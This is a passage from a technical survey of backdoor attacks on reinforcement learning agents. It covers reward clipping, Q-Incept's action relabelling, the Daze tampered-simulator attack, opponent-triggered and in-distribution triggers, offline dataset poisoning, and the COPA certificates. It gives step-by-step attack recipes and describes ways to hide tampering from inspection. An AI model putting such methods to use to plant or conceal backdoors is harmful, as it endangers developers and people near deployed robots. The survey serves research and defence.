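SleeperNets and TrojDRL let the attacker set the reward to any number, but every environment has a lowest and a highest possible reward. The developer can easily flag any reward outside this range, or clip it, which means replacing it with the nearest value inside the range. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, the three researchers behind SleeperNets test this check on their own attack. Genuine rewards in the Atari game Q\*bert lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. A range check catches these values without flagging or changing genuine rewards.

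### Why clipping defeats reward poisoning

Rathbun and colleagues explain the effect with a small example. The agent starts in a state with two actions. The ordinary action leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent receives +1 at every step from then on. The target action leads to Terminate, where the episode ends with nothing. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the ordinary action is worth

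$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The target action is worth 0.

Now the attacker adds the trigger to the starting state. Without bounds, SleeperNets would give a reward of 1 for the target action and −9 for the ordinary one. The −9 cancels the future reward from Prosper, so the totals are 1 and 0 and the agent learns the backdoor. If the training program clips rewards to the range from 0 to 1, the −9 becomes 0 and the ordinary action is worth 9 again, while the target action is still worth 1. TrojDRL's fixed rewards of $\pm c$ fail for the same reason, since clipping turns them into 1 and 0 however large $c$ is. With clipping, the attack fails in this example for any discount factor above 1/2. At 0.99, the ordinary action is worth 99.

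TrojDRL's strong attacker can also force the agent to take the target action during training, but this doesn't help here. Each time the attacker forces the target action, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends, so its estimate of that action's return settles at 1, while its estimate for the ordinary action stays at 9. Forcing is useful when an action has a high return but the agent rarely tries it. It doesn't raise an action's return, so here it probably just teaches the agent sooner that the target action is bad.

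An earlier theoretical paper, *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022), suggests a way around this. It studies poisoning without triggers, where the attacker wants the agent to follow a chosen policy everywhere and may interfere only when the agent departs from it. The paper proves that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing only the rewards or only the actions doesn't always work, but changing both works in any environment. Whenever the agent picks a wrong action, the attacker replaces it with the one the chosen policy would take and reports a reward of 0. The number of altered steps grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so their share shrinks as training goes on.

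### Giving the target action another action's result

Rathbun and colleagues' attack, Q-Incept, also pairs an outcome with an action that didn't cause it, but the attacker does this afterwards by editing the agent's stored experience. Suppose a car drove forward and stayed safely on the road. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and changes the stored action from "forward" to "turn right". The agent then trains on a record in which it saw the trigger, turned right and did well. When it later sees the trigger on a real road, it turns right and leaves the road.

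The theory describes an idealised version of this, again as a modified environment $M'$. If the agent takes action $a$ in a triggered state $\delta(s)$, the environment moves on from the clean state $s$ as if the agent had taken the action

$$\phi(\delta(s), a) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{a'} Q(s, a') & \text{if } a = a^+ \\ a & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q$ is the Q-function of the agent's current policy in $M'$. Choosing the target action therefore always brings the result of the best available action. In the example above, the target action now leads to Prosper. With a reward of 1 on top, it is worth 10, against 9 for the ordinary action. This holds at any discount factor, and every reward stays between 0 and 1.

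The attacker also adds a bonus for the target action and a penalty for other actions, as far as the reward range allows. As in SleeperNets, the attacker then corrects the previous step's reward, which limits the bonus. A bonus of $b$ adds $\gamma b$ to the value of the previous step, so the attacker has to subtract $\gamma b$ from that step's reward. If that reward was $\hat r$ and the lowest allowed reward is $L$, the bonus can be at most $(\hat r - L)/\gamma$.

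Rathbun and colleagues prove counterparts of SleeperNets' two theorems. The target action is optimal in triggered states, and the attack doesn't change which policies are optimal in normal states. The second result is less obvious here because the attacker has changed how the environment responds to actions. Replacing the target action with the best action never lowers a policy's value, so every policy has at least as high a value in $M'$ as in $M$. An optimal policy gains nothing from the replacement, because it already chooses the best action in the clean state. The highest achievable value is therefore the same in both environments, and the same policies reach it.

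The proofs make the same assumptions about triggered states as the SleeperNets proofs, and they also assume that the attacker knows the Q-function exactly. The proof of the first theorem also ignores the limits on the bonus and the penalty. With those limits, the target action can merely tie with the best ordinary action. If the previous and current rewards are both at the bottom of the range, the attacker has no room for a bonus or a penalty. This would happen often in a game where most steps give a reward of 0.

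### How Q-Incept approximates the theory

A real attacker can't make the environment respond to a different action after the fact. They can look for steps where the agent happened to take a good action and relabel those. To find them, the attacker trains a network of their own, using the DQN algorithm, on the agent's untouched experience. This gives an estimated Q-function, $\hat Q$. The attacker scores each recorded step by

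$$F(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(s',a')\right],$$

the estimated value of the recorded action minus an average of estimated values under the agent's current policy. The attack then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent finishes an episode undisturbed. The attacker notes the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
2. The attacker picks a share $\beta$ of the steps, favouring those with scores far from zero in either direction.
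3. They add the trigger to each of these observations. If the score is positive, they also change the recorded action to the target action.
4. They set the reward to the highest value seen if the recorded action is now the target action, and to the lowest value seen if it isn't.
5. They correct the previous reward as far as the range allows.
6. The agent trains on the edited record, and the attacker updates $\hat Q$.

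Steps with very negative scores are also useful to the attacker. In these steps the agent took a bad action, and the attacker leaves that action unchanged, so the agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to bad outcomes.

Step 4 is cruder than the theory because it uses the full range of rewards even when the previous step has no room for the correction. Rathbun and colleagues found that this gave higher attack success with a similar normal return. It also avoids the ties described above, but the guarantee about normal behaviour no longer strictly applies.

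### Results under bounded rewards

The tests used PPO agents in seven environments, with five training runs for each result. One environment, CAGE-2, simulates defending a computer network. Rathbun and colleagues limited the rewards in all three attacks to the range of honest rewards, and chose settings for the two older attacks that used the whole range. The table gives the attack success rate at the higher of the two poisoning rates tested in each environment.

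| Environment | Target action | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
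| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Q-Incept's agents also had the highest normal return of the three in five of the seven environments. The exceptions were Pacman and Highway Merge.

Clipping weakens the older attacks most where a single wrong action does serious harm. In Breakout, the player can stand still for several steps without losing anything, so even a small reward makes the target action worthwhile. In Frogger, where moving down at the wrong moment can end the attempt, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.3% cut SleeperNets' success from 46% to 0% and TrojDRL's from 44% to 4%. The additional triggered steps may have given the agent more evidence that the target action was a bad choice.

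Most of Q-Incept's advantage comes from relabelling actions. When Rathbun and colleagues left out the relabelling on CAGE-2 and kept everything else, success stayed below 5%. With it, the attack reached 100% at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, while neither older attack passed 6% even at 2%. On Q\*bert, poisoning 0.03% of steps gave 98% success, though 0.01% gave only 21%. Against a DQN agent on Q\*bert, Q-Incept reached 93% success at a rate of 0.5%.

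The results on Highway Merge are the best argument for bounding rewards. With unlimited rewards, SleeperNets reached 100% success there by poisoning 0.5% of steps. Under the bounds, Q-Incept poisoned 10% and reached 62%, with large differences between runs. Rewards in this environment are always positive, so the attacker can't impose a real penalty. Training is also short, which leaves little time to learn $\hat Q$. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a Q-function trained to convergence in advance, success rose to 93%. That attacker would need access to the clean environment beforehand, much as BadRL's attacker does.

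A range check can't detect Q-Incept, because every reward it writes is one that the environment could have given. But the attack also changed the recorded action on about half of the poisoned steps in most environments, and on 87% of them by the end of training on CAGE-2. A developer who keeps a separate log of the actions the agent sent to the environment could find these changes by comparing the log with the stored actions, provided that the attacker can't edit the log too. The attack also slows training, because the attacker has to train a second network. On one desktop machine, Q\*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets.

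### A simulator that never touches rewards

Q-Incept needs an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, by Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, studies an attacker who publishes a tampered simulator and waits for others to train in it. Widely used robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the user's own code computes the reward from that state. The attacker therefore can't see or change the rewards and doesn't know what task the agent is learning, so the paper's attack, Daze, has to work for any task.

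It relies on something that nearly all tasks have in common, which is that moving at random is a bad strategy. The simulator can use random movement as a punishment without knowing what the user rewards. It works like this:

1. In a normal state, the simulator carries out the agent's action honestly. With probability $\beta$, it adds the trigger to the state it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, or something close enough to it, the simulator does nothing. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
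3. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions. It marks the states during this period with a second alteration, such as added noise. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues call these "dazed" states.

Suppose a car in front of the trigger can expect a return of 10 if it drives normally, but only 6 after several random movements. The car goes back to the state worth 10 if it obeys the trigger and ends up in the state worth 6 if it doesn't, so it learns the backdoor from the user's own reward function.

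In theory, the agent loses no return by choosing the target action when it sees the trigger. In practice, doing so uses up one time step in which the environment's state doesn't change, which lowers the return only slightly at commonly used discount factors. More importantly, the simulator never carries out the target action in a triggered state. If the target action is "accelerate", the agent learns to choose it without ever experiencing the crash it would cause on a real road, where the car would actually accelerate.

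For continuous actions, the simulator sets the number of random steps to $k$ times the distance between the chosen action and the target action, where $k$ is a constant. Actions closer to the target therefore lead to fewer random steps, so the agent can learn the target action gradually.

### The assumption and the two theorems

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ reasonable if, in every state $s$,

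$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\left[Q_\pi(s, a')\right],$$

where $\mathcal{U}(A)$ means picking one of the available actions uniformly at random. A reasonable policy always does better than it would by choosing its next action at random. The assumption is that for every policy that isn't reasonable, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state. Acting at random is then never part of an optimal policy.

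Under this assumption, they prove the following:

- A policy that is optimal in the tampered environment $M'$ takes the target action in every triggered state.
- A policy that is optimal in $M'$ is also optimal in the honest environment $M$, in all normal states.

For continuous actions, the first theorem holds up to the tolerance that the attacker sets. The second theorem follows almost directly from the first. An optimal policy always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present, so the simulator never moves the agent at random, and the rest of $M'$ is the same as $M$.

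In some ordinary tasks, the assumption that random actions reduce reward fails in certain states. If two routes to the goal are equally long, for example, choosing between them at random loses no reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues argue that the attack should still work as long as the random steps might lead to a state where acting randomly does reduce reward. That seems right for an agent that learns perfectly, but a smaller loss gives a weaker training signal. Breakout, where a few wasted moves often do little harm, had the lowest attack success rate of the four Atari games they tested. With DQN agents, success on Breakout was 74% at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and 90% at 1%, compared with about 95% on Q\*bert at both rates.

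### Results in simulation

The main tests used PPO agents on five continuous control tasks. Three are standard MuJoCo tasks: Half Cheetah (a running robot), Hopper and Reacher (a jointed arm). In these three, the target action was −1 for every motor, which makes the robot fall over or stop. An attack succeeded if every part of the agent's action came within 0.2 of the target. The other two tasks, Intersection and Waiter, are simulations of real robots. The simulator added the trigger to 1% of steps throughout. The last column gives the additional share of steps the agent spent moving at random.

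| Task | Daze | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C | Return with Daze / clean | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 / 1,736 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 / 2,085 | 0.3% |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 / −5.4 | 0.19% |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 / 238 | 2.3% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 / 441 | 1.7% |

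The 1% poisoning rate understates how much Daze interferes, since the simulator tampered with about 3% of steps in total on Half Cheetah. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues say higher poisoning rates didn't help the other attacks and often hurt the agents' normal return, so they compared each method at its best rate.

The baselines are a bigger problem. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues created TrojDRL-C and SleeperNets-C themselves, adapting attacks designed for small sets of discrete actions by making the false rewards proportional to the distance from the target action. The comparison also leaves out UNIDOOR, which Ma and colleagues had designed for both discrete actions and continuous control. So the table is good evidence that Daze works on these tasks, but weaker evidence that an attacker with access to the rewards would do worse.

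The trigger in the three MuJoCo tasks was also artificial. The simulator appended an extra number to the agent's observation to mark triggered and dazed states. This guarantees that such states never occur naturally, as the theorems require, and it allows backdoor training to be studied separately from trigger design. But a real robot has no such spare input, so nobody could show it this trigger after deployment. Q-Incept's tests on Safety Car and CAGE-2 used the same method.

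Rathbun, Lin and colleagues also varied $k$ and the poisoning rate on Hopper. At a 1% poisoning rate, raising $k$ from 1 to 16 increased success from 40% to 96%. With $k = 8$, showing the trigger more often did not steadily increase success, which was 87% at a rate of 0.25%, peaked at 94% at 0.5%, and fell to 86% at 2%. Daze did even better against TD3, a continuous-control algorithm that learns value estimates, than against PPO, with at least 99.5% success on all three MuJoCo tasks. The researchers suggest that an algorithm like TD3 learns directly that dazed states have low value, whereas PPO gets a noisier signal from the returns of whole sequences of steps.

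On Atari, where the older attacks are strongest, Daze nearly matched them. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, it succeeded 99.3% of the time on Q\*bert, 99.9% on Frogger, 99.4% on Pacman and 97.6% on Breakout. SleeperNets succeeded every time on all four games, but only with full access to the rewards.

### From the simulator to real robots

In Intersection, a small wheeled Turtlebot has to wait for another robot to cross before driving on, and the target action is to accelerate. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away, and the target action is to accelerate while turning left. Both robots see through a depth camera, which measures distances instead of colours. The trigger is a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling, which someone could physically place in the scene. During training, the simulator slightly varied the trigger's position,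 size and pixel values so that the backdoor would still work in a real room.

The success rates in the table come from the simulator. For the physical robots, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues provide videos and the speeds recorded over a few runs, but no success rate. Without the foam shape, both robots did their jobs. With it, the Turtlebot drove into the other robot, and the Fetch robot spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The team made the simulated and real rooms look nearly identical, with plain walls to hide the background, so it is unclear how well the trigger would work in an ordinary room.

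They say this is, to their knowledge, the first reinforcement learning backdoor to cause harmful behaviour on real robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported one on a physical TurtleBot3 at about the same time.

### Finding a tampered simulator

A developer who watched Daze at work would see images with strange shapes or noise and a robot that occasionally moves at random. Robotics training often looks like this anyway, because developers deliberately vary the simulator's images, physics and actions so that the policy can cope with the real world, a practice called domain randomisation. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker could hide each part of Daze among these variations. The random movements resemble the action noise that developers add for robustness, and the dazed states resemble sensor faults. The team's own depth camera,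 for example, returned patches of zeros when it faced bright objects.

The amount of data also helps the attacker. Robot training can involve hundreds or thousands of simulated copies of the robot running at once, so nobody can look through all the data they produce. Rewards are easier to check, because each is a single number that the developer can usually recompute from the state.

This is only an argument about what an attacker could do, because Rathbun, Lin and colleagues didn't hide Daze in a working randomisation package and test whether anyone could find it. A statistical check might also be able to tell Daze from ordinary action noise. Daze's random movements depend on whether the agent has just taken one particular action in front of one particular object, and ordinary noise doesn't. When the agent obeys the trigger, the published version of Daze also returns the same state twice,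 as if a moving robot had frozen for one step. The researchers propose looking for correlations between triggers, random movement and the target action, but they expect it to be hard to avoid many false alarms, and no such detector exists yet.

Their immediate advice is to use open-source or in-house simulators and inspect the code, which they call helpful but not infallible. Daze's code has to compare the agent's action with a fixed target and discard the action if the two differ. Honest randomisation doesn't need that comparison, so finding it is strong evidence of tampering. But the attack takes only a few lines, which are easy to miss in a program as large as a physics simulator. Inspection is impossible if the supplier ships only a compiled program or runs the simulator on its own servers.

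An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to rewards, even when the simulator is clean. *Fox in the Henhouse* (ICML 2026) describes an attack through third-party policies that developers bring into training. These policies poison the data only through legitimate interactions with the environment, so inspecting the simulator's code would not reveal the attack. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack's highest success rate was above 90%, and it cut the victim's return by 80%.

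## What other triggers and entry points work against policies?

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker changes what the agent observes by adding a patch of pixels, a foam shape or an extra number. An attacker can't always do this to a deployed agent. For example, someone who wants to disrupt a self-driving car can't easily edit its camera feed, but can drive another car in front of it. Researchers have therefore built backdoors that respond to another agent's moves, to a sequence of events or to an ordinary-looking scene. They have also planted backdoors through shared datasets, practice opponents, software libraries and trained weights, without breaking into the training machine.

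### An opponent's moves

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) planted backdoors in agents that play physical games against each other. Simulated humanoids or four-legged robots race to opposite finish lines, try to get past a blocker, or wrestle. The opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a while, usually at the start of the match. This is a legal move, and the backdoored agent responds by playing to lose.

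The trigger is short, but the agent has to keep playing badly after it ends, so its policy needs a memory. Wang, Javed and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Its memory fades within a few hundred steps, so the agent should lose quickly. Freezing on the spot isn't always quick, because a frozen four-legged robot blocks its opponent's path. They therefore trained a separate "fast-failing" policy to maximise

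$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(c - R_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that normally guides the agent towards winning and $c$ is a negative constant. Subtracting $R_t$ makes losing pay, and $c$ adds a penalty for every step the match continues. This policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a frozen agent, depending on the game.

The attacker then has to combine the failing policy with a normal one. A program that switches between them would work, but a customer could find the switch in the code. Wang, Javed and colleagues hid it inside a single network:

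1. They ran the switching program against an opponent that sometimes performs the trigger, and recorded the program's observations and actions.
2. They left the position of the switch out of the record.
3. They trained the LSTM to reproduce the recorded actions, a method known as behavioural cloning.

The network can match the record only if it learns to recognise the trigger from its own observations and remember it. Using the recorded action as a label avoids the difficulties of reward poisoning. But the attacker has to run the whole training process, so the attack suits a supplier of finished models.

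| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored agent's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the humanoid race, however, most triggered matches ended in a tie, and the agent lost less than half as often as it did without the trigger, so the trigger also made its opponent less likely to win. Longer triggers had a stronger effect. In the four-legged race, the backdoored agent still won 41% of matches after a five-step trigger, but only 5% after a 100-step one. Fine-tuning on 1,000 normal matches raised the win rate under the trigger in three of the four games, by at most 15 points,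 and further fine-tuning barely changed that rate.

### Triggers spread over time

*BehaviorGuard* (2026), a defense paper, distinguishes instant triggers, which fit in a single observation, from sequential ones, which span several steps. One of its sequential examples is a 2022 attack by Yu and colleagues that uses a pattern across successive states. Each state can look normal, so a filter that checks one observation at a time may miss the pattern.

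A brief trigger can also have a lasting effect. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) trained an agent on a mixture of normal episodes and episodes in which the trigger appeared at one random step. In the triggered episodes, the agent received the user's rewards before that step and the attacker's rewards after it, so it learned to pursue the attacker's goal for the rest of the episode once it had seen the trigger.

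### Triggers that belong in the scene

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) distinguishes "simple" triggers, which lie outside the set of observations that an environment can produce, from in-distribution triggers, which lie inside it. A grey corner on the screen of an Atari game is a simple trigger. An in-distribution trigger in Breakout could be a particular combination of ball position, speed and direction.

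They tested the idea in LavaWorld, a small grid in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger is a row of lava squares that meets the main river of lava to form a T or a cross. During training, an agent that saw this shape earned a reward only for stepping into it. The trained agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 episodes without the shape, and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it. Someone looking at the triggered level would see nothing unusual. In 2025, Ashcraft and colleagues followed up with four test environments for in-distribution triggers.

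These triggers violate the SleeperNets theorems' assumption that triggered states never occur naturally, and they can activate the backdoor by accident during the owner's tests. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that is possible but very unlikely. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) requires in its definition that the conditions be "exceedingly rare" in the natural environment.

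### One compromised member of a team

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents learn to complete a task together, so one faulty agent can make the whole team fail. Ashcraft and Karra tried this in Pursuit, a game in which agents have to surround a randomly moving target. They retrained one of four pursuers with a reward for getting within one step of completing the circle and a penalty for completing it, and it learned to hold back at the last moment. But a successful hunt normally passes through that same last step, so this pursuer would presumably fail in ordinary tests too, which makes it closer to sabotage than to a backdoor.

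MARNet, a 2022 attack on cooperative teams, requires much more control. According to the comparison in *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker must change the agents' observations and rewards during training, and their observations again in deployment. *BLAST* (2025) plants the backdoor in only one agent, so the attacker has to supply just one team member, which is much easier than compromising them all. It alters that agent's reward so that its behaviour harms the rest of the team. In tests of three training algorithms in Pursuit and in SMAC, a set of battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, the paper reports a high attack success rate with little change in normal performance.

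In *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026) use one hostile agent to trigger backdoors in its teammates. The teammates may not be able to see this agent, so during training it is rewarded according to how much each of its actions changes what they observe. It learns to affect their observations with only a few actions, and the teammates are trained to malfunction when they receive those observations.

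### A printed patch on the floor

Two papers from early 2026 tested backdoors on physical robots. One introduced Daze, the tampered-simulator attack. The other, which Huang and colleagues first posted in January, introduced DGBA, whose trigger is a printed patch on the floor. Their robot, a small TurtleBot3, steers using a camera and a laser scanner that measures distances. The attacker can change what the camera sees but not the laser readings. Because those readings vary with the robot's position, the policy never receives exactly the same triggered observation twice.

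Instead of a single patch, DGBA uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. It produces many variants of the patch, each suited to the current camera image. The attack starts from a policy that already navigates well, and repeats these steps in a simulator:

1. The attacker picks the 5% of time steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, since these affect the policy most.
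2. The attacker adds a generated patch to each of those camera images, varying its size, angle and brightness and sometimes covering part of it.
3. The attacker trains the policy to output the target action on these images, such as turning right or driving straight into an obstacle.
4. The attacker holds the policy fixed and trains the diffusion model to make patches that produce the target action more reliably.

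For the physical test, Huang and colleagues printed one generated patch and laid it on the robot's route. The robot performed the target action in 83.5% of trials. Without the patch, it reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. At the same poisoning rate, BadRL succeeded in 57.0% of trials, TrojDRL in 34.5% and SleeperNets in 21.3%. When the victim used TRPO, a relative of PPO, DGBA succeeded in 76.3% of trials.

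The comparison favours DGBA because step 3 adds a training objective that pushes the policy directly towards the target action. The older attacks have to teach that action indirectly, through rewards. Adding the objective requires control of the training code, but Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only alter a small share of the training data.

The tests that remove one part of DGBA at a time are more informative. Attack success fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, to 51.6% with random steps poisoned, and to 56.7% without the changes in size, angle and lighting. Huang and colleagues argue that varied patches help the backdoor cope with changing laser readings, but they assert the key inequality without proving it. The variety may instead prepare the policy for how a printed patch looks through a real camera.

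### Poisoned recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience, which suits tasks where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Many developers download these recordings from public collections, so anyone who can publish or edit such a dataset is a potential attacker.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, point out that it isn't enough to add a trigger to some recordings and lower the rewards. This teaches the agent to avoid the recorded action when it sees the trigger, but not which harmful action to take instead. The dataset may not contain many harmful actions either, because its contributors usually recorded competent agents. BAFFLE finds them as follows:

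1. The attacker trains a policy on the dataset to minimise the return instead of maximising it.
2. The attacker randomly selects 10% of the recorded steps and asks this bad policy what it would do in each.
3. The attacker adds the trigger to those steps, replaces the recorded action with the bad one, and sets the reward higher than 75% of the rewards in the dataset.

Gong and colleagues poisoned datasets for three simulated walking robots and a lane-keeping car, and trained agents on them with nine offline algorithms. The robots' trigger set three velocity readings to their median values, and the car's was a small white patch in the corner of the camera image. Without the trigger, poisoning reduced returns by an average of 3.4%. When the trigger was present for 20 consecutive steps, returns fell by 63.2% for Hopper, 53.9% for Half-Cheetah, 64.7% for Walker2D and 47.4% for the car, measured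 on a scale from the worst policy to the best clean one.

The trigger reduced the robots' returns much less when its 20 steps were spread out than when they were consecutive. Showing it for one step in every 50 of a 1,000-step episode reduced returns by only 28.3%, 12.9% and 14.9%, presumably because the robots could recover from a single bad action but not from 20 in a row.

The figure for the car should be treated with some caution because five of the nine algorithms failed to learn the task, with normal returns below 50, compared with 440 for the best clean agent. The three that drove well lost 9%, 36% and 36% of their return under the trigger. Gong and colleagues conclude that no algorithm was immune, but the 9% loss suggests that at least one was hard to attack on this task.

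Fine-tuning on clean data changed returns with the trigger present by between −0.9% and +8.1% on average. Neural Cleanse flagged only two of the 36 poisoned agents, because it searches for a trigger that always produces the same output, but BAFFLE's harmful action varies by state.

Many offline algorithms are also conservative, which means they avoid actions that the dataset rarely contains. CQL (conservative Q-learning), for example, lowers its value estimates for such actions, so it can suppress a poisoned action despite the false reward. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack for these algorithms that poisons only 5% of the data. It makes three changes to BAFFLE:

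- **Which steps to poison.** The attacker trains a Q-function on the clean data and picks the steps where its estimate differs most from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. These steps have the largest influence on training.
- **Which trigger to use.** The attacker takes a reading that normally varies together with others and sets it to its 95th percentile, leaving the others unchanged. Each reading stays in its normal range, but the combination is unusual.
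- **Which action to teach.** The attacker starts from the recorded action and moves it a few small steps in the direction that lowers its estimated value. The result is harmful but stays close to actions in the dataset.

With the trigger at every tenth step, CS-GBA reduced the return of a CQL agent on Walker2D from 3,430 to 452. BAFFLE, with twice the poisoning rate, reduced it from 3,402 to 1,336. But the CS-GBA agent still scored 3,166 with the trigger at every twentieth step, so the attack depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. Choosing steps at random instead left the return at 2,972, even with the trigger at every tenth step.

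A trigger that is too ordinary can also hurt the agent's normal performance. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their own trigger with BAFFLE's median trigger in tests on Hopper, a CQL agent's normal return fell from 1,941 to 978, low enough that an owner would notice. They suggest that the agent confused normal states with triggered ones.

### Certificates against poisoned recordings

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of poisoned trajectories can't change what a policy does. A trajectory here is the recording of one episode. The method works like this:

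1. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of 50 groups, based only on the trajectory's own content.
2. The developer trains a separate policy on each group.
3. When the agent is in use, the 50 policies vote on every action.

Adding or deleting a trajectory affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading action to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 2. A lead greater than $2K$ therefore means that $K$ such changes can't alter the decision. Suppose 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to drive on. The lead is 20, so the decision is safe against nine changes. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so the decision is safe against four replacements. Even a unanimous vote of all 50 policies can't guarantee safety against more than 25 changes.

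The second guarantee is a minimum return. A search algorithm finds the actions that $K$ changes could produce at each step, follows every resulting path and reports the lowest total reward. This requires an environment where the same action always has the same result.

Wu, Li and colleagues tested three training algorithms on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on a motorway simulator. Policies for Freeway tolerated the most poisoning. Good actions in Freeway stay similar from one step to the next, so adding up the votes from several recent steps increased the winning action's lead. In the other two environments, adding up votes this way often weakened the certificates. The main drawback is that the developer has to train and run 50 policies instead of one, and each learns from only about 2% of the data. Splitting the data into fewer groups takes less computation but generally gives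 weaker guarantees.

These certificates would not protect against BAFFLE. The Half-Cheetah dataset has a million steps, or about 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. BAFFLE alters 10% of the steps at random, so it touches practically every trajectory, while COPA with 50 groups covers at most 25 changes. COPA also needs a fixed list of actions to vote on, which the robot tasks don't have. It is better suited to defending against an attacker who contributes a few bad trajectories to a large dataset. The certified minimum return also assumes a clean environment during deployment, so it doesn't cover an attacker who shows the agent a trigger at that stage.

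### Practice opponents

Developers often train an agent alongside other agents, such as a self-driving car among simulated drivers, and may download those other agents from someone else. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes SCAB, an attack in which a downloaded agent plants a backdoor in the agent being trained just by interacting with it, without directly tampering with its observations, rewards or policy.

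The malicious agent normally plays to win. Occasionally, it performs the trigger, doing nothing for four steps, then uses a small network to infer the victim's actions from changes in the game. If the victim performs the target actions, such as standing idle for four steps, the malicious agent starts losing deliberately. The victim then collects real rewards from the game, and its training algorithm credits the preceding actions. Once the malicious agent has given away a set amount of reward, it plays to win again.

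Suppose a boxing agent can normally expect to score 5 more points, but can expect 8 if it stands idle after the trigger, because its opponent then stops defending itself. Standing idle becomes the better choice under the game's own rules. Later, an opponent who knows the backdoor can perform the trigger and attack while the agent is idle.

The success rate above 90% that *Fox in the Henhouse* reports is a peak. The table covers victims trained with PPO, with 3% of the data corrupted. The last column is the victim's return when its opponent performs the trigger in 30% of all steps.

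| Game | Network | Attack success | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Without long-term memory | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | Without long-term memory | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | Without long-term memory | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

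Only one of these six victims exceeded 90%, and none of the six trained with DQN did. The large falls in return also happened only when the opponent was very persistent. When the trigger took up 10% of the steps, the boxer with the LSTM still scored 67.9. LSTMs were more vulnerable throughout, probably because they are better at linking an action to rewards that arrive much later. Pong was the hardest game to attack, and a Pong player can do well while ignoring its opponent.

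SCAB still did nearly as well in Boxing as two attacks with far more access, TrojDRL (99.1%) and BACKDOORL (93.6%). Its main weakness is that the malicious agent has to keep track of its own rewards and switch between behaviours, which a standard neural network can't do by itself. A developer who accepts only plain network weights would probably keep out the current version.

### Software libraries and finished weights

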